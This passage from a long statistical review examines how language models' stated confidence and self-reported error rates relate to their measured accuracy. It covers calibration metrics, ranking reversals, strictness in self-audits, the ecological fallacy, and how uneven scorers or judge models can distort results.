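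Recalibration requires answers already known to be right or wrong, including enough wrong ones. A random sample of ten answers from the overconfident model has an 11% chance of containing no errors, and such a sample could not show how often the model is wrong when it states 90% confidence. Shen used 200 labelled questions for each set. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 labelled questions, although they studied token probabilities on mathematics questions, not stated confidence.

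The labelled answers also need to resemble the ones the observer wants to grade. Ma and colleagues found that maps transferred unevenly between datasets and between models. In Shen's study, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the science questions, almost no correction, and 8.94 on questions about common misconceptions. For a self-audit, someone would have to check a sample of the model's claims on the same kind of task, and any errors they made would carry over into the new confidence values.

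### How accuracy alone changes calibration scores

Suppose the overconfident model becomes more accurate but still says 99% whenever it is right and 90% whenever it is wrong.

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.405 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.188 | 0.162 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.099 | 0.081 | 1 |

Both calibration scores improve because a smaller share of the answers are wrong, and the wrong answers account for nearly all of the penalty. The same thing happens whenever two models have the same confidence distributions for right and for wrong answers. If E stands for an average, then

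*Brier = a × E[(1 − c)² | right] + (1 − a) × E[c² | wrong]*

The two averages are the same for both models, so their scores can differ only because of the accuracy *a*. The 90%-accurate model's lower ECE does mean that someone who took its confidence at face value would be misled less, but it isn't evidence that the model is better at judging its own answers.

Shen's results suggest that this explains much of the apparent advantage of larger models. For every model and question set, the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%. On the science questions, accuracy rose from 33.7% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 91.8% for the largest, and the ECE before recalibration fell from 0.497 to 0.023. The larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with model size.

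Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, tested how often accuracy determines which of two models looks better calibrated. They compared larger and smaller models from the same family, and the same models with more and less reasoning, then repeated each comparison with three controls for accuracy. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence for two Qwen2.5 models on trivia questions. The 7B model answered 41.4% of the questions correctly, and the 72B model answered 71.7% correctly.

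| Comparison | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, no control | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Only questions that both got right or both got wrong | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| 72B answers reweighted to 41.4% accuracy | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Both models rate the same pool of answers | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The reweighting counts each right answer from the larger model (72B) as 0.58 of an answer and each wrong one as 2.07. Without a control, the larger model looked much better than the smaller one. It looked clearly worse after reweighting, and about the same on questions where the two models had the same result. It was still better when both models rated the same pool of answers.

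Across all models, question sets and measures of confidence, the ranking reversed in 265 of 720 comparisons (37%). When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions, 122 of the 265 reversals held in at least 95% of the samples. Reversals were more common when the two models' accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points. All the models were open-weight, so the rates may differ for the leading commercial models.

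Reweighting can penalise good calibration, so a reversal doesn't prove that the less accurate model is better calibrated. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, while another is right 40% of the time and always reports 40%. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. Reweighting the answers to an accuracy of 40% raises the first model's ECE to 0.30 and leaves the second's at 0. The reversals do show that the original rankings depended heavily on accuracy, which makes those rankings poor evidence of which model grades its own answers better.

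### How confident are models in practice?

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. It reports an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Its detailed tables give 81% and 72% if every question counts equally, but the gap is 9 points either way.

The gap varied a great deal between question sets. These are averages over the eleven models, calculated from the published tables:

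| Question set | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law-school admission test | 84.0% | 58.6% |
| Judging whether a supplied answer is true | 68.9% | 52.1% |
| True-or-false trivia | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Predicting a person's age at death | 60.6% | 53.4% |
| Science trivia | 91.0% | 96.2% |
| Reading comprehension | 82.0% | 94.4% |

Models were overconfident on the four sets with lower accuracy and underconfident on the two easiest. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect, and it appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does.

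The age-at-death questions tested the effect while keeping the type of question constant. Each model predicted a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and stated the probability that its prediction was correct to within a certain number of years. Michael and colleagues calculated the true probability from US life tables. For predictions within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For predictions within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

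Models differ widely, which the averages don't show. On the logic puzzles, four models got about 96% right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45% right with an average confidence of 64% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B was right 33.7% of the time with a stated confidence of 88.8%, while o3 was right 96.5% of the time with a stated confidence of only 81.5%. The set had only 86 usable questions, but these differences are far too large to be due to chance.

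The supplied-answer task is the closest to a self-audit, because the prompt presented the answer as the model's own. Researchers had prepared the answers, and about half were false. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 95.7%, compared with 59.9% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.8%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. That ECE alone doesn't show whether o3 gave false answers lower confidence, since a model that always reported 52% confidence would have an ECE at least as low.

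ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested some newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so always saying 82.7% would have given it a score of 0.143. Its actual score was lower, which means its confidence also helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

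Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score, 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that was right 60% of the time and always said 60% would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would score 0.24, worse than the guesser.

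A more accurate model isn't always better calibrated. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.27, more than twice that of GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 was much better calibrated than Gemini 3 despite an accuracy of only 41%. Higher accuracy usually improves a model's calibration score, so the difference here must come from how the models assigned confidence.

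### When the average hides a weak spot

A good overall figure can also hide overconfidence on one type of question. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* gives a possible example. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1-nano read invented case descriptions and decided whether each patient's symptoms came from Alzheimer-type decline or from depression. It was right in 93.5% of 108 trials with an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was mildly underconfident overall.

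Five of the model's seven errors came from one condition, in which the evidence moderately favored Alzheimer-type decline but some symptoms pointed to depression. Its accuracy there was 44.4%, and its average confidence was 72.8%. The overall ECE of 0.151 did not reveal this overconfidence because the errors fell in bins with enough correct answers from other conditions to offset them. The ECE equals the amount by which overall accuracy exceeded average confidence, which is possible only if no bin was overconfident.

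The condition had only nine trials, from three cases each worded three ways. Even if the nine trials were independent, the 95% interval for the true accuracy would run from about 14% to 79%, which includes the stated 73%. The result illustrates how an average can hide a weak spot, but nine trials are too few to establish that this model has one.

In the same experiment, GPT-4.1-nano also resembled the overconfident model in one respect. Its Brier score was 0.077, worse than the 0.061 it would have scored by always stating 93.5% confidence. But its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.5 for the constant answer.

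## Why can models that report fewer errors make more of them?

When a model grades its own claims, it flags some of the wrong ones as errors and usually some of the correct ones too. The reported error rate counts both, so it depends on how readily the model flags claims as well as on how many are wrong. If models differ more in how readily they flag claims than in how often they make errors, the model with the lowest reported error rate can easily have the highest actual rate.

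### What makes up a reported rate

Let *p* be the true error rate, *h* the share of wrong claims that the model flags, and *f* the share of sound claims that it flags. Flagged wrong claims then make up *hp* of all the claims, and flagged sound claims make up *f*(1 − *p*). The reported rate *q* is the sum:

*q = hp + f(1 − p) = f + (h − f)p*

In the earlier example of ten claims, the strict model flagged three of the four wrong claims and three of the six right ones. So *h* is 0.75, *f* is 0.5, and the reported rate is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 60%. The lenient model flagged two wrong claims and no right ones, so its reported rate is 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

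A stricter model flags more of its wrong claims and more of its sound ones, so *h* and *f* rise together. Sensitivity determines how far apart they can be. If a model can't distinguish its wrong claims from its sound ones, *h* equals *f*, and the reported rate is *f* whatever the true error rate. Only a model that flags every wrong claim and no sound ones is sure to report its true error rate.

Suppose three models have the same sensitivity. Each model's doubt about its claims follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for sound claims and 1.2 for wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. The models differ in their thresholds and in how often they err.

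| | Strict model | Middle model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt threshold | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Wrong claims flagged (*h*) | 84% | 58% | 27% |
| Sound claims flagged (*f*) | 42% | 16% | 4% |
| True error rate (*p*) | 36% | 42% | 48% |
| Reported error rate (*q*) | 57% | 34% | 15% |

The reported rates put the models in the reverse of their true order, even though all three rank their own claims equally well. With a shared threshold of 1.0, they would have reported 31%, 34% and 36%, which is the right order. But the differences would have been small, because *h* − *f* is 0.42 at that threshold, which shrinks a 12-point difference in true error rates to 5 points in the reports. Lowering the best model's threshold by 0.17 would be enough to cancel that 5-point difference.

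### Recovering the true rate

Someone who knows *h* and *f* can solve the equation for the true error rate:

*p = (q − f) / (h − f)*

For the lenient model, this gives (0.150 − 0.036) / (0.274 − 0.036) = 0.48. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models that grade other models' answers. It also works for a model that grades its own.

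Lee and colleagues also show that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true error rate is below a certain point and too low when it is above it. In the notation used here, that point is *f* / (*f* + 1 − *h*), which is 73% for the strict model, 27% for the middle one and 5% for the lenient one.

The correction needs each model's own values of *h* and *f*. If an observer used the middle model's values for all three, the corrected error rates would be 98%, 42% and −2%. The models would still be in the wrong order, and the errors in the estimates would be larger than before the correction.

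Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which an outside judge reported fewer errors for the model that made more. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but the raw grades from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen (*h* − *f* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen). Correcting both models with the same *h* and *f* put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model with its own *h* and *f* avoided this confident mistake, but the interval for the difference ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, because dividing by a small *h* − *f* magnifies any error in the estimates.

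Estimating *h* and *f* also requires checking some of the model's claims, and those checks may be more useful than the self-audit. Suppose someone checks 200 randomly chosen claims from the lenient model. The share found wrong estimates the model's error rate to within about 7 percentage points. Using the same 200 claims to estimate *h* and *f* and correct the reported rate gives a margin of about 20 points, even if the model has audited an unlimited number of claims. Lee and colleagues identify conditions in which the correction works better than human checks alone, but here *h* − *f* is too small for that.

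If a model flags nothing, the correction fails completely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that monitored agents carrying out transactions for users. The judge detected only about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and in one batch it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero from such an insensitive judge gives almost no information about the true rate.

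### Do models really differ in strictness?

Models' strictness can be compared directly only when they grade the same material. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), three models audited the same 300 solutions to difficult science and mathematics problems, looking for any that reached an answer through an invalid shortcut, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fitted. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 26.4% of the solutions, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 25.8% and GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%.

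The published overlaps suggest that GPT-5.2 differed mainly in having a lower threshold for flagging solutions. Gemini and Claude gave the same verdict on 92.5% of solutions, at least two auditors flagged 29.5%, and all three flagged 22.0%. These figures imply that GPT-5.2 flagged nearly every solution that either of the others flagged, plus about 17% of the sample that neither flagged. Two auditors that rank solutions similarly but use different thresholds would produce this pattern.

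GPT-5.2 was also strict with its own work. It flagged 35.3% of its own solutions, while the other two auditors flagged 21.6% of them, so someone comparing self-reports would have thought GPT-5.2 took more shortcuts than the other auditors found. It flagged other models' solutions slightly more often, at 41.9%. (Both of these GPT-5.2 rates are below 46.4%, so they probably come from a different set of audits.)

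The twelve-model experiment has no shared set of claims, but its published rates still set limits on *h* and *f*. Qwen3-8B reported an error rate of 13.0%, but its measured rate was 48.7%. Even if every flag was correct, it flagged only 13.0 / 48.7, or 27%, of its wrong claims. GPT-4o-mini, whose exact reported rate was 20.1%, flagged at most 45% of its wrong claims. Kimi-K2.5 reported a rate 15.1 points above its measured rate, so it flagged at least 27% of its sound claims. These limits assume that the model's and the judge's lists of claims are interchangeable, which is only roughly true.

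If all twelve models had the same separation as the invented ones, 1.2, their thresholds would have to range from about 0.3 for Kimi-K2.5 to 1.9 for Qwen3-8B to produce their reported rates. The invented thresholds in the three-model example cover about the same range.

### Poor ranking is a separate problem

However, the twelve models differ in sensitivity. The two that reported the fewest errors, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, were also among the three worst at ranking their own responses, along with GPT-5.4-nano.

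Low sensitivity makes a reported rate less informative because it brings *h* and *f* closer together. Qwen3-8B's AUROC of 0.58 corresponds to a separation of about 0.29. If it separated individual correct and incorrect claims no better than that, *h* − *f* would be about 0.06, and a rise of 10 percentage points in its true error rate would raise its reported rate by only 0.6 points. Its reported rate would then mostly reflect its general tendency to flag claims, whether or not they are wrong.

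But low sensitivity doesn't by itself make the reported rate low. GPT-5.4-nano ranked its responses almost as badly as Qwen3-8B but reported nearly four times as much over-inference, so the difference must come mainly from strictness. Models that ranked their responses poorly also didn't consistently make more errors. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between AUROC and measured rate, recalculated from the published tables, is only about −0.15.

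Among the nine models with an AUROC of 0.74 or more, the correlation between reported and measured error rates is about −0.37. With nine models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.70 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The negative relation may also exist among models that are better at ranking their claims, but these data can't establish it.

### From uninformative to misleading

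Differences in strictness are enough to make reported rates nearly useless for comparing models. Making them point in the wrong direction takes something more. If *h* − *f* has the same value *g* for every model, the equation for *q* gives

*covariance of q and p = covariance of f and p + g × variance of p*

The last term is positive for any model that ranks better than chance. If strictness is unrelated to error rates, the covariance of *f* and *p* is zero and reported rates still rise slightly with true ones. Reported rates fall as true rates rise only if the models that make more errors are also more lenient, by enough to outweigh the last term. For a *g* of 0.42, *f* has to drop by more than 0.42 points for each extra percentage point of error. In the three-model example, *f* falls by 38 points while the error rate rises by 12.

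Across the twelve models, the standard deviation is 4.1 percentage points for measured error rates and 12.1 for reported rates. With a *g* of 0.42, the differences in measured rates would account for a standard deviation of only 1.7 points in the reported rates. If strictness were unrelated to error, the expected correlation between measured and reported rates would be about 1.7 / 12.1, or +0.14. With a correlation this weak, choosing the model with the lowest reported rate would be little better than choosing at random.

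The correlation was −0.60, so the lenient models in this sample tended to make more errors. It is unclear whether leniency and error are linked or whether the pattern in these twelve models is due to chance.

### Between models and within them

The correlation between reported and measured error rates is negative across models but positive within each model. When Sun and colleagues compared each model's responses with one another, the rank correlation ranged from 0.13 for Qwen3-8B to 0.64 for Qwen3.6-plus. Both results can hold because thresholds that differ between models can change the order of the models, but a threshold that stays the same across one model's responses can't change the order of those responses.

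The ecological fallacy is inferring a relation between individuals from a relation between groups. The best-known warning against it is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which compared immigration and illiteracy in the 1930 US census. Among people aged 10 or over, 9.9% of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the United States, a correlation of +0.118 between foreign birth and illiteracy. But across the nine census divisions, the correlation between the percentage born abroad and the percentage illiterate was −0.619. The sign can reverse like this if immigrants settle mainly where most other people can read.

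Robinson explained that percentages for a group fix only the totals of a table, while the relation between individuals depends on the cells inside it. Likewise, a model's reported and measured error rates fix how many claims it flagged and how many were wrong, but not how many of the wrong ones it flagged. Gemini-3-flash's reported and measured rates were both 41.1%. They would be the same whether it flagged exactly its wrong claims, 41.1% of its claims at random, or none of its wrong claims and 70% of its sound ones.

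Robinson also gave a formula that links the levels. Rearranged, it is

*r = η*<sub>X</sub>*η*<sub>Y</sub>*r*<sub>between</sub> *+ √(1 − η*<sub>X</sub>*²) √(1 − η*<sub>Y</sub>*²) r*<sub>within</sub>

Here *r* is the correlation across all individuals, and *η*² is the share of a variable's variation that lies between groups. For self-audits, the individuals are responses and the groups are models. Measured rates differ little between models, so the correlation across all responses could well be positive even though the correlation across the twelve models is negative.

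A related pattern is Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population reverses within its subgroups. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that it is more common than psychologists think, and most likely when people draw conclusions about one level from data on another. With self-audits, someone could wrongly conclude from a good AUROC within each model that the model with the fewest flags is the most reliable, or from a negative correlation between flags and errors across models that a model's least-flagged responses are its worst.

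*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar split for language models working in different languages. It compared a model's confidence with how much its answers depended on its written reasoning. The correlation was −0.97 across languages but −0.01 across questions in the same language. The paper explains that a cause acting on a whole language, such as a lack of knowledge in that language, should produce this pattern. Strictness could act on a whole model in the same way.

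### Confident witnesses

Psychologists faced the same problem when they studied whether confident eyewitnesses are more accurate. Most early studies compared different witnesses. *Eyewitness Accuracy and Confidence* (Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth, 1989) also compared answers from the same witness. The researchers showed 96 students slides of a car hitting a pedestrian, then analysed their answers to 38 questions and their confidence in each answer, rated from 1 to 10. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.14 between witnesses and 0.17 within them, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in both cases.

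Individual students' average confidence ranged from 2.6 to 7.6, which suggests they used the scale very differently. Smith and colleagues also cite an earlier face-recognition study in which people who were more confident when right were also more confident when wrong, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.70. Part of a person's stated confidence therefore seems to be a general habit, much like a model's strictness.

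In 1993, Perfect, Watson and Wagstaff compared eyewitness memory with general knowledge. The relation between confidence and accuracy differed between the two domains when they compared people with one another, but not when they compared each person's own answers. A plausible reason is that people learn from school and quizzes how their general knowledge compares with other people's, but rarely get such feedback on their memory as witnesses. A model grading its own answer likewise has no information about how strictly other models grade theirs.

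### Does strictness make a model write more carefully?

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model's awareness of doubtful claims may also restrain it when it writes. They describe Claude, GLM and Kimi as strict self-auditors with more of this restraint, and GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B as lenient ones with less. This would produce a negative correlation between the errors a model reports and the errors it makes, but they did not test this explanation, and their own data give it mixed support.

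Of the three strict models, GLM-5.1 fits the pattern best. Its reported error rate was high (49.6%), and its measured error rate (40.2%) was slightly below the average of 41.6%. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest reported rate of all the models, but its measured rate (43.1%) was above average. Claude-Opus-4-6 had the second-lowest measured rate, but its reported rate (41.6%) was close to the average of 40.1%.

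Strict models made about as many claims as the others, although more restrained models might be expected to make fewer. The rank correlation between a model's reported rate and the number of claims the judge found in its responses is about −0.09. Restraint could still affect what kinds of claims a model makes. In the published breakdown by label, models that flagged more tended to have a smaller share of claims that the judge labelled Fabricated (a correlation of about −0.57) but a larger share labelled Stereotype (about +0.45). Neither correlation is quite significant at the 5% level with twelve models, but a general restraint on unsupported claims should have reduced both kinds.

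A small memory experiment in the same paper gives further reason for doubt. Each model kept a profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation, and Sun and colleagues counted the attributes it had inferred. The models they call strict inferred far more than the lenient ones. GLM-5.1 ended with an average of 121.5, Claude-Opus-4-6 with 104.5 and Kimi-K2.5 with 75.0, compared with 27.0 for GPT-4o-mini and 23.5 for Qwen3-8B. This evidence is weak because the experiment covered only two users, the models were told to keep earlier entries, and many of the inferences may have been reasonable.

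*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* also suggests that a model that readily criticises its answers may not have produced them carefully. After the researcher revealed who had written each text, DeepSeek V4, the least accurate and most confident of the six models, attributed its mistakes to stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. However, admitting mistakes after seeing the right answers, as it did, is much easier than finding them in a self-audit.

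### Does general capability explain both?

More capable models might make fewer unsupported claims and also notice more of the ones they make. Strict self-grading and low error rates would then be correlated without either causing the other. Psychologists have proposed a similar explanation for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their performance. They suggest that judging an answer takes much the same skill as producing it.

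Half of the comparisons within model families fit this explanation. The larger Google and Qwen models reported more over-inference than the smaller ones and had lower measured rates. DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-5.5 don't fit, because they had slightly higher measured rates than the smaller DeepSeek-v4-flash and GPT-5.4-nano. The weak correlation between AUROC and measured rate also counts against a version of the explanation in which weak models err more because they can't recognise unsupported claims.

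*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) supports the capability explanation at first sight. Six models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and stated their confidence. The weaker models, such as Mistral and Phi-3, overestimated their performance the most, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. GPT-4o was more overconfident about the languages it did badly in, mostly rare ones such as COBOL and Prolog.

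If all the models state similar confidence, differences in accuracy alone can produce this pattern, just as they can produce differences in calibration error. The paper acknowledges a long debate over whether the human effect is also a statistical artefact.

Confidence that barely changes with accuracy can explain why weak models overrate themselves, but not why reported and measured error rates were negatively correlated in the twelve-model experiment. If every model flagged 40% of its claims, the models with the most errors would understate their error rates the most, but the correlation would not be negative. A negative correlation requires the weaker models to flag fewer claims than the stronger ones.

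The code study's correlation tables are inconclusive. In them, overestimation rises with performance, but it is defined differently, as stated confidence minus a score based on which of two questions the model felt surer about. The entries for models and for programming languages are also identical, including a p-value of about 0.00000002. A rank correlation of 0.775 among six models can't produce a p-value that small, so the entries for models are probably a copying error.

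### Could it be chance?

In the permutation test by Sun and colleagues, about 2% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least as negative as the observed one. If strictness and error are unrelated, the expected correlation should be slightly positive, which would make such a result even rarer. But with only seven families, a few developers whose models happen to be both lenient and prone to over-inference could produce the pattern even if the two traits are not generally connected.

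Differences in how models list their claims could also contribute. Splitting a supported fact into several small claims lowers a model's reported error rate even if the model grades no more leniently, while splitting up guesses raises the rate. Errors in the judge could affect the measured rates as well.

Chance, combined with large differences in strictness, is therefore still a reasonable explanation. The evidence that models differ in strictness is much stronger than the evidence that strict models make fewer errors.

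### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could measure strictness separately from writing by having every model audit the same claims. For example, they could take 50 claims from each of the twelve models, chosen so that people had labelled 300 as supported and 300 as unsupported. Each model would grade all 600 without being told which model wrote each one. This would give *h* and *f* for every model, with a margin of error of at most 6 percentage points. It would also remove differences in how many claims are unsupported and in how models divide a response into claims.

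The researchers would then compare each model's strictness on the shared claims with the error rate in its own writing. Capability could still explain a correlation between the two, so they would also need to compare models with similar scores on general tests. They could test the restraint explanation more directly by training copies of one model to audit more strictly, without training them on writing tasks, and checking whether their writing changes.

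| Explanation | Strictness on shared claims and errors in writing | Effect of training a model to audit strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness restrains writing | Strict models make fewer errors, even among equally capable models | Fewer unsupported claims in its writing |
| Capability drives both | Strict models make fewer errors, but not among equally capable models | Little or no change in its writing |
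| Chance | No consistent relation in a new set of models | Little or no change in its writing |

Twelve models would be too few for the comparison between models. Researchers would need about 20 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.6, and nearly 50 for −0.4. Several models from the same developer would provide less evidence than the same number from different developers, so the study would need as many model families as possible.

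## What if the measured error rate is itself wrong?

A measured error rate comes from a scorer, which may be a program, a judge model or a person, and scorers make mistakes. Mistakes that are equally common for every model usually leave the models in the right order, but mistakes that are more common for some models can create a pattern that doesn't exist in the models.

### Even and uneven scoring errors

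Suppose models A, B and C have true error rates of 40%, 42% and 44%, and the models with more errors also report more errors. Two judges grade their claims. Both wrongly flag 5% of sound claims and miss, on average, 10% of unsupported ones. The even judge misses 10% for every model, while the uneven judge misses none of A's, 10% of B's and 20% of C's.

| Model | Reported rate | True rate | Even judge | Uneven judge |
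|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 39.0% | 43.0% |
| B | 35% | 42% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| C | 50% | 44% | 42.4% | 38.0% |

The even judge keeps the models in the same order but shrinks the gap between A and C from 4 points to 3.4. Sampling noise hides small gaps more easily, so such errors tend to weaken a correlation. The uneven judge turns a perfect positive correlation between reported and true rates into a perfect negative one.

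Scoring errors also affect a single model's AUROC. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time with an AUROC of 0.80, and the scorer marks a random quarter of its right answers wrong. Of every 55 answers marked wrong, 15 are actually right. Those 15 are a random sample of the right answers, so comparing their confidence with that of the answers marked right gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average. The measured AUROC is therefore 40/55 × 0.80 + 15/55 × 0.5, or 0.72. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that errors unrelated to confidence pull the AUROC towards 0.5 without favoring any measure of confidence.

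### A scorer that failed on long answers

Cacioli's study of four small models shows how much an uneven scorer can matter. The original scorer accepted an answer if it matched a listed form of the correct answer or had at least 85% character similarity to one. This works for short answers, but if the listed answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the similarity is only about 36% and the scorer marks the answer wrong.

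The models differed in how often they answered in full sentences. People checked 1,200 answers and found that the scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli then added a rule that accepts any answer containing a listed form as consecutive words. Agreement with the human labels rose from 0.76 to 0.86, but with a false-positive rate of 1.4%.

The table shows the effect on the TriviaQA results, including normalised information, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that a model's confidence removes.

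| Model | Accuracy, old scorer | Accuracy, new scorer | Normalised information, old | Normalised information, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Under the old scorer, less accurate models had more informative confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00 between accuracy and informativeness. Correcting the scorer weakened the correlation to −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. Most of the change came from Mistral, the most verbose model. Under the old scorer, Mistral had appeared to be the least accurate model and to have the most informative confidence.

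Mistral's AUROC was higher with the old scorer (0.855) than with the new one (0.792). Random scoring errors would have lowered it, making Mistral's confidence look less informative than it was. So the correct answers that the old scorer rejected must generally have had lower confidence than the ones it accepted. Santilli and colleagues call this a mutual bias, where one factor, such as answer length, affects both the scorer and the confidence measure. In their tests, answer length alone competed well with real confidence measures when the scorer relied on word overlap, but came last when a language model did the scoring.

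Several of Cacioli's other results held under the new scorer, including the twofold range in normalised information and its stability across temperatures for three of the four models. Science and technology became the weakest subject for all four models, whereas geography had been Gemma's weakest under the old scorer. The correlation between normalised information and the benefit of answering only the most confident half of the questions rose from 0.80 to 1.00. Cacioli writes that Gemma's confidence was the least informative on both datasets, but in the paper's table Mistral has a lower value on Natural Questions (0.085, compared with Gemma's 0.108).

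The new scorer still makes mistakes, more often for some models than others. In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of the answers it rejected were correct, and this share varied by a factor of 2.4 between models. If that share were 10% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 24% for Mistral, Mistral would be more accurate than Llama. Cacioli calls the corrected values better than the old ones but not final.

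### How well was the judge checked?

The twelve-model experiment used a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, as its judge. Santilli and colleagues found that language-model judges agreed best with people and were the least affected by answer length, so the failure in Cacioli's study is less likely here. Other uneven errors are still possible.

Sun and colleagues had one person label 400 claims, 100 for each of the judge's four labels, without seeing the judge's label or which model had made the claim. The person and the judge agreed 95.0% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.900. Chance alone would give 50% agreement because the judge had flagged exactly half of the sample, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50).

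In 14 of the 20 disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the annotator considered unsupported. It labelled all 14 Reasonable, a label that is more common in the full data (about 32% of claims) than in the sample (25%). When the sample is weighted to match the full data, the estimated average rate of over-inference is about 45.5%, compared with the published 41.6%. If the judge made the same errors for every model, this correction would raise each model's rate by 3 to 5 points and leave the models' ranking almost unchanged.

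The 95% agreement doesn't show that the judge erred equally often on every model. An even split of the sample would give 33 claims per model, and two disagreements among 33 claims are compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from about 1% to 20%. The four models with the lowest reported rates had an average measured rate only 6.5 points above that of the other eight. Suppose the judge had missed unsupported claims amounting to 0.7% of all claims from those four models and 7.2% from the others. Its average agreement would still be 95%, but scoring errors would account for the whole gap. There is no sign that the judge was this uneven, and Sun and colleagues could check by sorting the 20 disagreements by model.

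They argue that their main findings depend on how the models rank and should therefore hold for other judges that apply the same rules. That is reasonable if the errors affect all models equally, but errors that affect some models more than others can change the ranking. They left a check with a second judge to future work.

Two labellers can also agree because they share a mistake. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), both human raters marked requests for clarification as incorrect answers, though the rules said to count them as abstentions. Agreement was high, but the researchers still had to relabel 247 replies and replace their published figures. In the twelve-model experiment, the annotator and the judge both followed the rule that the user's request doesn't count as evidence. The rule was deliberate, but it raises the measured rate for any model that often restates the request.

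### Different lists of claims

The reported and measured rates also come from different lists of claims. GPT-5.5 listed 33.8 claims per response where the judge listed 12.0, and Qwen3-8B listed 10.3 where the judge listed 14.1. Sun and colleagues reply, without testing it, that the number of claims depends on who extracts them but the proportion of over-inference is stable.

Splitting a text into more claims leaves the error rate unchanged only if the longer list has the same mix of supported and unsupported claims. Take the sentence "You share a modern apartment in Seattle with your cat", written about a user who works in Seattle and has mentioned a cat. If the sentence counts as one claim, it is unsupported because nothing shows that the apartment is modern, so the error rate is 100%. If it counts as three claims, about the apartment's style, its location and the cat, only the first is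 unsupported and the rate is 33%.

Research on fact-checking suggests that a measured error rate can depend on how a text is split into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore, the proportion of a text's claims that a source supports, changes with the splitting method. *TriQua* (2026) makes the same point about claims that combine several details, where one wrong detail can cause the whole claim to fail. *MedScore* (2025) compared ways of extracting claims from medical answers and found that one method returned no claims for 14.67% of responses, while another produced mostly invalid claims in a small manual check.

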